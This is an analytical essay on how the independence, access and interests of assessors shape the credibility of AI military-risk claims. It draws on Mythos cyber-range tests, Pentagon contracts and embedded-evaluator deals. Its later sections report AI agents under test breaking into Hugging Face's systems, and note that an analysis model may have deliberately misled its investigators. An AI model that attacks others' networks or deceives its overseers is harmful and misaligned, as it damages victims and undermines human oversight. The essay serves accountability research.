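# How the independence of assessors affects the credibility of claims about AI military risk

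## AI military risk, its assessors and the meaning of independence

AI military risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence in armed conflict, or from AI that helps someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological or chemical attack. Few people can observe this risk directly, so the public learns about it from assessors, meaning any person or body that publishes a judgement about it. Many assessors gain or lose by what they publish.

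In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and wrote that it was "capable of" attacking a company's network from start to finish without human help, at least where the network is small and poorly secured. Anthropic based this claim on the work of an outside tester, who ran an early version of the model through several cyber ranges, which are practice networks with faults common in real offices, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It failed on another range, which imitated operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment), and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

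The account is fairly candid and includes failures, but it omits much of what a reader needs to decide how far to believe it. In it, Anthropic does not name the tester or give the terms on which the tester worked. The ranges are private, so nobody else can rerun the attack. "Capable of" could also mean one success in a hundred attempts or ninety-nine.

### Four kinds of claim

Anthropic's claim is about capability, or what a system can do under stated conditions, and its meaning depends mostly on those conditions. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The testers directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no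 active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Uplift is the improvement AI gives a person at a harmful task, compared with the same person without it. In October 2026 the US company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale's research lead told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. Scale ran roughly 30 models on the questions and found them about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. These scores don't establish uplift, because that requires setting the same task to people with the model and people without it. A novice might have found many of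 the right answers in a textbook, or the third that the best models get wrong might include an essential step.

Other claims concern reliability in military use, meaning how dependably a system behaves when an armed force works with it. Some vendors market language models as ready to replace human analysts who merge intelligence from many sources. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter objects that such models invent facts, that the Pentagon often lacks the clean data they need, and that their outputs are hard to explain or verify. The essay is equally critical of the alarm raised by several studies, which found that off-the-shelf models escalate unpredictably in simulated crises, often to nuclear use. In a study by Panter and a co-author, an instruction as simple as "be cautious" significantly reduced the escalation. This is a fair criticism of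 the earlier studies, but it also slightly weakens the case for the models, because if one phrase in the prompt changes how readily a model escalates, a commander has reason to worry about untested phrases.

The same success rate can cause concern because it shows that a system is capable or because it shows that the system is unreliable, depending on how the system is used. Three successes in ten attempts is a serious matter if an attacker can keep trying, while an intelligence tool with that success rate would be worse than useless to the force that fielded it.

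Claims about the balance of power go furthest beyond the evidence. Panter warns that extreme scepticism about military AI could give less scrupulous competitors an advantage. That may be right, but it depends on how fast rival states adopt the technology and how useful it proves in war, and no laboratory test can measure either. Such claims therefore rely on forecasts, which depend heavily on what the forecaster already believes about the rivals. A claim of this sort warrants caution when its main support is a result from a cyber range.

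### Who the assessors are

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which know their models best but also sell them, test those models themselves and publish the results. In a 2024 keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Outside tests now exist, but as of January 2026 most still relied on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

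Defence contractors such as Palantir and Anduril make claims about AI products they hope to sell to armed forces. Commercial testing firms build and run tests of other companies' models. Scale AI does this with DualChem, and Panter also describes it as competing for the Pentagon's AI business, so one company can belong to both groups.

The best-known non-profit assessor is METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out work on their own. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

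Britain's AISI, a state body, has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI since 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the US standards agency NIST, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI, Scale's partner on DualChem, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* says CAISSI has $10 million a year for this work, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

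University researchers design tests and criticise other people's, often with no more access than any customer has. Expert panels pool judgements and seldom test anything themselves. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from one such panel, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

All of these assessors except the developers are outside evaluators when they examine a system that is not their own. An outside evaluator is not part of the company whose system it examines, whether or not that company pays it. Being outside the company does not settle whether an evaluator is independent.

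### The parts of independence

People use the word "independent" loosely. Some companies call their internal audit departments independent because those departments do not answer to the product teams. Brundage and colleagues reject this use as too weak to give credible assurance. The word is more useful when it covers several properties that a reader can look up separately.

Independence, in the strict sense, is an assessor's freedom from the assessed party in four respects: money, selection, access and publication. Each is a matter of degree. An assessor is less independent financially if the assessed party pays it or might do so later. Selection matters even when the fee is fixed, because a company that can choose among testers can choose a lenient one. The assessed party may also control what the assessor sees and for how long, and whether the findings are published and in what words.

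Independence of outlook is harder to define, and contracts don't record it. An assessor may be independent on all four counts and still share the assumptions, training or loyalties of the people it assesses. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which close-knit teams censor their own doubts, as a reason to bring in outsiders. But the pool of experts in advanced AI is small, and many of them hold shares in the companies that build it, so an outsider may think much like the insiders.

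METR is more independent of AI companies in its funding than in its access to their models. It accepts no payment for evaluating models and relies on donations, but companies supply the access and computing credits that its research needs. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She mentions the free access and METR's openness to donations from individual employees of AI companies, though METR excludes senior decision-makers and keeps these donations below half of its funding.

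CAISSI is publicly funded, so it does not raise the same concern about developers' fees. But it has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone could alter or mute the findings in deference to the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. An informal reporting line is not evidence that anyone has changed a result, but the lack of publication is still a problem because outsiders cannot assess the centre's findings.

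CAISI's remit also bears on its independence of outlook. According to NIST, the centre is meant to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international standards. It also assesses Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its tests of these models may be sound, but readers should know that the centre also has a mandate to advance US interests.

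### Conflict of interest, bias and belief

A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or other, that could sway an assessor's judgement, whether or not it does. Bias is an actual tendency for the assessor's published judgements to lean away from what the evidence supports. A reader can often establish a conflict of interest from public facts in a few minutes, but establishing bias takes far more work, usually several comparisons with assessors who looked at the same questions and had no such stake.

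*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for much more outside auditing of AI companies, and its many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models. Such organisations would matter more if the paper's recommendations were adopted. This conflict of interest does not change the quality of the argument, but it gives readers a reason to look hard at the costs and objections that people in that position might pass over. Brundage and colleagues do concede that auditing has real costs, some of them permanent. Bias can also arise without a financial interest. A professor who has defended one view of AI for ten years has a reputation at stake, and may not notice how this affects their judgment.

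Credibility needs a similar distinction. Warranted credibility is how far people ought to believe a claim, given how reliably its source reports the truth. If a source would have published the same claim whatever the tests had found, its word gives no reason to believe the claim. Perceived credibility is how far an audience actually believes the claim, which may be more or less than is warranted. The words "external testing" in a company's document may impress readers who know nothing about the tester, while readers may discount a company's honest report of a failed test because a company wrote it.

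Brundage and colleagues write that company statements "lack the credibility afforded by statements free of conflicts of interest". It is plausible that people find company statements less credible. Whether they should is an empirical question that depends on how much, if at all, conflicts of interest distort what assessors report.

### Why competence and access count as well

A person with no ties to any company, no training in biology and a free chatbot account is completely independent but has almost nothing useful to report about biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's own staff usually have both access and a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have neither.

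Poor access can lead testers to underestimate what a system can do. To estimate the most a system could do if misused, a tester needs a version without its safety guardrails. A tester who has only the public product may mistake refusals for inability.

Assessors need competence to interpret results correctly. Mythos Preview failed the AI Security Institute's "Cooling Tower" range, which simulates an attack on operational technology. The institute looked at where the attempts had stopped and found that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A hasty tester might have reported that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Chemical and biological questions need different specialists, and few testing organisations employ every kind. Brundage and colleagues suggest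 subcontracting, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

A reader can check a claim like Anthropic's in roughly this order. The first step is to find out what the company and its tester stand to gain or lose, and the second is to establish who controlled access, payment and publication. The third is to compare the claim with any outside tests of the same system. This is easier for cyberattacks than for biological weapons or battlefield use, where the comparison has to take other forms. Research on conflicts of interest, much of it from fields older than AI, then helps the reader judge how much those interests are likely to have influenced the result. The last step is to decide how much weight the single assessment deserves and combine it with others.

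## Finding out what an assessor stands to gain or lose

A reader can identify an assessor's interests largely from public records, often within an hour. The reader first traces the claim to whoever published it first, because an outlet that repeats it may have different interests from the body that made it. The reader then lists that body's funders, contracts, shareholdings and policy aims, and notes which conclusion each would favour. It is best to do this before reading the evidence, because afterwards a reader who dislikes the conclusion can easily find a motive behind it.

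Tracing a claim to its origin sometimes reduces the number of sources. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a passage on its website in which an expert attacks the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. The passage comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), and the expert, Heidy Khlaaf, is the institute's chief scientist. A reader who saw both pages could easily mistake one critic for two.

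Contracts take more care to interpret. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon has a ceiling of $200 million, which many reports give as its value. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that the department had committed only $2 million under it, less than the $3.5 million OpenAI received for training at US Cyber Command. Both the ceiling and the commitment matter, because the hope of future work can sway a company as much as money already paid. In a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) note that public databases leave out classified contracts and that the government has removed some others. Failing to find a contract is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

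Shareholdings can tie a tester to a company whose models it tests. Scale AI, the firm behind the DualChem chemistry questions, sold a 49% stake to Meta, which builds AI models and also hired Scale's chief executive. That stake gives Scale an incentive to mark Meta's models well and those of Meta's rivals poorly. Scale's Pentagon contracts also give it an incentive to conclude that language models are useful to armed forces.

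### Assessors without a product to sell

Governments also have interests, which can differ within one government. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI's agreement, and CDAO (2025) describes its mission as accelerating the department's adoption of AI, so it has a reason to find AI reliable. A defence ministry may also favour alarming assessments of rival states' AI because they help it ask for money. Legislators have partisan incentives. Senator Warner, in a letter published by his office (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), criticises the department's January 2026 AI strategy for omitting governance. He may well be right, but he is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration.

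Academics need grants, data and publishable results, and a striking finding in either direction is easier to publish than an inconclusive one. They may also hold military contracts. One reason Congress created the flexible agreements that the Pentagon now uses for AI prototypes was to bring in universities. Past roles also matter. SecurityWeek quotes Helen Toner, interim head of a Georgetown University research centre, on anxiety about over-reliance on battlefield AI. She sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, which may make her better informed about the industry, less friendly to it, or both.

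Groups funded by donations have no product to sell, but they are committed to a cause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* invites readers to apply for jobs "reducing AI risk". Most people who choose such work, and most donors who pay for it, already believe that the risk is serious. The organisation would lose much of its purpose if the risk turned out to be small.

The industry's critics deserve the same scrutiny. The AI Now Institute wants governments to hold military AI to the standards of traditional safety engineering, which is Khlaaf's own field, so findings that current tests are inadequate suit both her and the institute. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and discloses this in its story. The summary of *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a later article by Intercept reporter Biddle (2026), calls the technology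 world's doomsday scenarios "imaginary". A reader might expect The Intercept to pursue evidence of present military harm harder than evidence of future catastrophe.

### Why a developer's interest has no single direction

An AI developer has reasons to play down the dangers of its products, but it can also profit from alarm about them.

| What the developer claims | What it may gain | What it may lose |
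|---|---|---|
| Its model can break into computer networks | Buyers who want a powerful tool; rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet | Sales, if regulators restrict the model or customers take fright |
| Its model is too unreliable for some military use | A reason to refuse that use; a name for honesty | Military contracts, and the confidence of other buyers |
| A rival state is catching up | Public money and lighter rules | Foreign sales, if the state tightens export controls |
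| Its model is safe | Sales and lighter rules | Its reputation, if an accident follows |

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it kept the model from the public and gave a small group of organisations access for security testing. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, cybersecurity experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims. A warning that a model is too good at finding software flaws also makes the model more appealing to companies that want to find flaws in their own software.

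Anthropic linked danger to sales more directly when it announced its Pentagon agreement in 2025. It offered the department its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" and called Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. Companies may also be seeking contracts when they propose safety measures. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures.

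Defence contractors benefit most clearly from claims about the balance of power. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that the West "has empirically lost deterrence" against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. If the Pentagon believes him, it has a reason to buy faster and with fewer checks, and Palantir is among the firms it would buy from.

A warning that a model is unreliable is likely to hurt its developer's sales more than a warning that it is powerful. A buyer who fears a powerful model may still want it, but hardly anyone wants a model that picks the wrong target. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to say more about their models' frightening abilities than about their errors.

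### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm whoever makes it if people believed it. Courts have long given some such statements extra weight, on the reasoning that people seldom tell lies that hurt themselves. A company might call its model safe whatever its tests had found, but it would rarely announce a damaging fault unless it had found one. This reasoning holds only if the statement would really harm whoever makes it, so the reader has to check that it would.

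In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. Euronews (2026) quotes him as saying that some uses were outside what today's technology can "safely and reliably do". The refusal hurt Anthropic's business. DW reports that the Pentagon left the company out when it signed classified-network agreements with its competitors. The Pentagon also banned Anthropic's services until a judge overturned the decision in August. The $60 billion in the title of Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) is roughly everything Anthropic had raised from investors, so it overstates the likely loss.

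Amodei's statement also served his interests. Unreliability is a good reason to give for refusing a use that one opposes on other grounds, and a public refusal may please customers and staff. Even so, the statement deserves more weight than a vendor's praise of its own product. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that Amodei called OpenAI's Pentagon contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo during the same dispute. That comment does not deserve the extra weight, because it hurt a competitor and he lost nothing by making it.

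An assessor's sacrifice may turn out to be temporary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release, yet the company put a model of the same class on public sale about two months after the April announcement. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales rather than the whole market, and a reader who treated the withholding as a large sacrifice in April should have revised that judgment in June. The later release does not show that the original warning was insincere, since better safeguards could have changed the decision.

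Employees can speak against their employer's interest too. TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as writing that the world "should not have to rely on trust in AI labs". But he wrote this while OpenAI was being criticized for its Pentagon contract, and he also said the company had updated the contract's wording to deal with the problem. The message as a whole probably did OpenAI little harm.

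An admission also adds less to an assessor's credibility when the facts are already public. Toh and Ayoub write that Anduril acknowledged the importance of catching faults in controlled tests only after its drones had crashed in Army and Air Force trials and drone boats running its software had forced the Navy to halt an exercise. By then, denying the problem would probably have hurt the company more than admitting it.

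### The Pentagon's risk-forecasting contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Under the agreements, all four companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". According to the contracts, this is because the companies know what is coming next and can help the department understand the risks of their near-term models and avoid strategic surprise.

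The companies also agreed to give feedback on the department's AI adoption strategies and to brief it on likely future applications. Each company would therefore forecast the dangers of its own future products while advising the customer on adopting them.

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that this is a conflict of interest and that it lets AI companies take over life-and-death decisions that belong to democratic bodies. She says the forecasts these companies have published offer little evidence and focus on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or a threat to humanity's existence. She wants the public to rely on independent assessment instead. She also doubts that the companies are fit for the task, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

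Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on the contracts. OpenAI replied in general terms that its tools support legitimate national security work and block uses that cross its published limits, but it did not address the point about forecasting. The Intercept reports no reply from the department to Khlaaf. The best defence of the contracts is the reason stated in them, that the people building an unreleased model know it better than anyone outside the company. The department would be careless not to ask them.

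That defence justifies asking the companies, but not relying on them alone. The Intercept's reporting does not establish what the companies forecast or whether the department sought a second opinion, so the contracts are evidence of a conflict of interest but not yet of bias. Testing Khlaaf's claim that earlier forecasts were skewed would mean comparing them with what happened.

Official documents need checking too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), a companion story, describes a released contract that asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Until someone produces the signed contract, readers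 can say only that the department appears to have asked for the clause. The Intercept reports no such dispute over the forecasting clause, which appears in all four agreements.

### Contractors' influence on buying and testing

Companies can also shape the rules under which the military buys and tests AI, and Toh and Ayoub describe several ways they can do this. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, roughly twice what it spent in 2020, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, roughly three times its 2020 total. Lockheed Martin still spent far more than either. A former Anduril director became under secretary of the Army, responsible for its acquisition strategy. He has promised to give up his remaining shares and stay out of most matters affecting the company. Executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab took commissions in the Army Reserve to advise on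 AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies, but their advice could still increase demand for what their employers sell.

Contractors' role in testing affects credibility more directly. The Pentagon relied on Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. Industry leaders have also urged the department to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software sufficiently. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the Federal Aviation Administration's delegation of checks to Boeing, which experts believe contributed to two fatal crashes. A vendor that writes the test can benefit by choosing tasks that its products do well, without falsifying any results.

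Some of the strongest evidence in the report comes from the Pentagon. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which links the military with Silicon Valley, reviewed its own guidelines for responsible AI. It found that vendors tended to omit even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". A government unit gains little from reporting that its own safeguards do not work, so this is close to a statement against interest.

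The evidence that contractors caused the rules to loosen is weaker. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons, but he had his own reasons for wanting faster purchasing, and the report doesn't show that a contractor asked for the cut. The Brennan Center also has a stake here, since it has long campaigned against corporate influence on policy, and Toh and Ayoub recommend campaign finance reform. The lobbying totals and appointments they report are easy to check, and a reader can accept those while being less sure about cause and effect.

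### Khlaaf and Myers West on weakened risk thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the broader accusation that AI companies and AI safety organisations have together weakened the risk thresholds for military AI. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act to reduce it.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from a premise they take from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War: society should decide how much risk to accept, through its representatives and regulators, and engineers should only measure the risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Limits may be harder to set for a general-purpose model in a war than for a reactor, which has a fixed purpose and failures that engineers can list. Khlaaf and Myers West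 admit that agreeing on thresholds may take decades, and armed forces will make choices about AI in the meantime. These difficulties are a reason for public officials to set provisional limits, but not a reason to leave the job to vendors.

The paper's next premise is that governments have set no such thresholds for AI, so technologists have set them instead. This seems overstated. The Pentagon already has a directive on autonomous weapons and a safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which the paper itself says defines thresholds for acceptable risk. Officials could apply both more strictly. In 2023 they relaxed the directive, which had required testing to "ensure" that systems would minimise failures and now requires only "sufficient confidence". Officials therefore share the responsibility, whatever the industry wanted.

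Khlaaf and Myers West also hold that technologists excuse lower standards by invoking an arms race with China and speculative dangers to human existence. Fear of losing a race is a reason to move fast, but fear of extinction is more naturally a reason to delay. Anthropic has taken both sides. It said in 2025 that democracies must maintain technological leadership, and in 2026 it refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons. The paper's sources for the arms-race argument include an essay co-written by the director of the Center for AI Safety, so the charge against safety groups has some basis. The evidence for it is still much stronger for companies with weapons-related contracts than for safety groups in general. Even when a speaker profits from an arms race, that doesn't show there isn't one.

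Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about vocabulary is stronger. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Engineers often express the required performance in numbers. At the least demanding of the usual four levels, a safety function may fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the most demanding, no more than 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that AI companies also use the term "safety case" for claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe. An official who knows the term from engineering might assume that the company has met the same standard.

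A defender of the companies can reply that tests of dangerous capabilities explore what a person could do with a model that has no fixed use, which failure rates do not capture. The paper concedes that applying systematic safety thinking to such tests can be constructive. But this reply justifies the tests, not the borrowed name, which companies could change to avoid the confusion.

Khlaaf and Myers West are mostly right about benchmarks. They argue that a score on general tasks cannot show that a system is fit to select targets, and they compare this to aviation, where authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not aircraft in general. General tests can still help weed out weak models before expensive field trials. Some vendors also accept that general ability is not enough. Amodei, for example, said that certain military uses were beyond the technology.

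The paper concludes that lower thresholds will cost civilian lives and weaken the United States. Whether that follows depends partly on what the AI replaces. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard because AI fails in ways that people don't and that are harder to predict. That is a good reason not to approve a system merely because its average error rate is lower than a soldier's, but the soldier's error rate still matters, since a military that rejects the system will go on making those errors.

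## Checking access, payment and control over publication

An assessor with no stake in the result can still publish a misleading report if the company chose what it saw and cut what it wrote. After looking up an assessor's interests, a reader should therefore look up the terms of the particular assessment. Five questions cover most of what matters:

- Who chose the assessor, and from which candidates?
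- Who paid, whether in money or in kind, such as free use of a model?
- What could the assessor see, for how long, and who selected it?
- Who could cut, change or delay the report?
- What could the assessor not check?

Careful assessors answer these questions in the report itself. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In a footnote, METR added that both sides informally understood the approval as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusion because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A company would be most tempted to use that right,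 despite the informal understanding, if a finding were very damaging.

When a report has no such note, the assessor's terms were probably no better than these, since an assessor would have good reason to advertise better ones. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes common principles for disclosure, arguing that evaluators' differing positions and interests lead them to disclose different things.

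### Access at the company's discretion

A company decides who may examine a model it has not released. An evaluator that wants more access than customers get has to stay on good terms with the company. It can write more freely if it is willing to lose that access, but it will then have little to report. Evaluators face this trade-off between access and independence for as long as the company can grant or refuse access at will.

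A company can influence its evaluators without threatening them. In 2024, Rumman Chowdhury complained about companies grading themselves. She has since told Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that evaluators know something is expected of them in return for access, whether or not anyone says so.

An assessor that refuses payment can still depend on a company for access. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each one either as a partnership or as having no company involvement. The evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models are partnerships. Those without company involvement are of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test without permission. Even with a downloadable model, an outsider can't see how the company trained it or what its staff know about its faults.

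Companies also need evaluators, because a favourable report does little to help a company under suspicion if nobody trusts the evaluator. A respected evaluator such as METR therefore has some bargaining power, since it can withdraw and explain why. Commercial testers such as Irregular, a security firm that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, are in a weaker position because the companies they test are also their customers.

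State evaluators have often relied on the developer's consent as well. In 2024 the American and British safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biological, cyber and software tasks before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A state body has no fee to lose, but under a voluntary agreement it can lose early access to the next model if the company changes its mind, or if the company's government objects to a foreign institute seeing it.

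### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to examine how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the terms of their work in far more detail than most evaluators provide, which makes the investigation a good case for applying the five questions.

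OpenAI chose the investigators. It paid them no fee but let them use its models for the analysis for free, a benefit they valued at roughly $400,000. It also set the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions and left out others, including how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether OpenAI had investigated properly, and what it planned to fix. The report therefore provides evidence about what the agents did but does not endorse how OpenAI handled the incident.

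OpenAI originally planned for the team to spend two days on its premises. The team arrived on the evening of 29 July and started with about 80 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had selected these, so the team asked for a broader set. OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board on which the agents had exchanged messages, but the copy arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions.

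On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a proposal for more complete records. The team offered to proceed without them if the report could clearly describe what was missing, and OpenAI accepted because reconstructing the records would take substantial extra time. OpenAI also invited the team back for 5 and 6 August.

During that period the team found a way to estimate how much it was missing. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the writer in only three cases. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six, then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, so after two visits the investigators still lacked records of most of what they had come to study.

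OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts, this time using a simple search that the team could inspect. It invited the team for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. The team repeated its sampling and concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. All the graphs in the published report, and most of the analysis, come from this last set of transcripts.

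OpenAI deserves credit for repeatedly inviting the investigators back and for running a check that confirmed how incomplete its first selection had been. But each extension was OpenAI's decision. If it had declined to continue after the second visit, the public would have received a report based on a minority of the evidence, with a caveat that many readers would have skipped. Other assessors could also use random sampling, because it let outsiders measure a gap in the records without relying on the company's assurance that it had handed over everything.

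The investigators still could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign that this was false. They also had too much material to analyze by hand in the time available, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on. Wijk and colleagues found that it sometimes interpreted the agents' behavior charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using OpenAI's own product for the analysis made the investigators dependent on the company in a way that a reader would not discover by asking about money.

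OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The team's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The team says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The team also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

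In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their claims and conclusions.

This admission is credible because it could hurt METR, whose influence depends on its reputation for independence. It shows that access can influence a report without any pressure from the company. Wanting the public to learn about the next incident is also a harder motive to guard against than greed, because an evaluator who softens a sentence for that reason may think it is the responsible thing to do, while one who does it to win a contract probably knows it is wrong.

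The effect of this worry on the report is unknown, because no version written without it has been published. The worry probably affected emphasis and tone more than the counts of agents and messages, which OpenAI could have checked and which are already damaging. A reader can reasonably accept those counts while giving less weight to the report's praise for OpenAI's openness.

### Embedded evaluators and the open letter

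An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator that works inside a company with access to its internal systems, records or staff. In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have editorial independence.

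A few days after Amodei's promise, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on the minimum conditions for such work, and the number later passed 200. According to the conditions quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. The letter also calls for broad access, independent control over findings and protection from retaliation.

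Under these conditions, a company could still pay its evaluator a fixed fee, and the evaluator could still hope for repeat work. METR's policy of refusing payment is stricter. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also bars individual staff members from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

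NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the agreement with METR and the three-tier system for evaluators that Anthropic announced a week later. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

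On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces many of the terms, and Mother Jones lists further restrictions. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication and other limits |
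|---|---|---|---|
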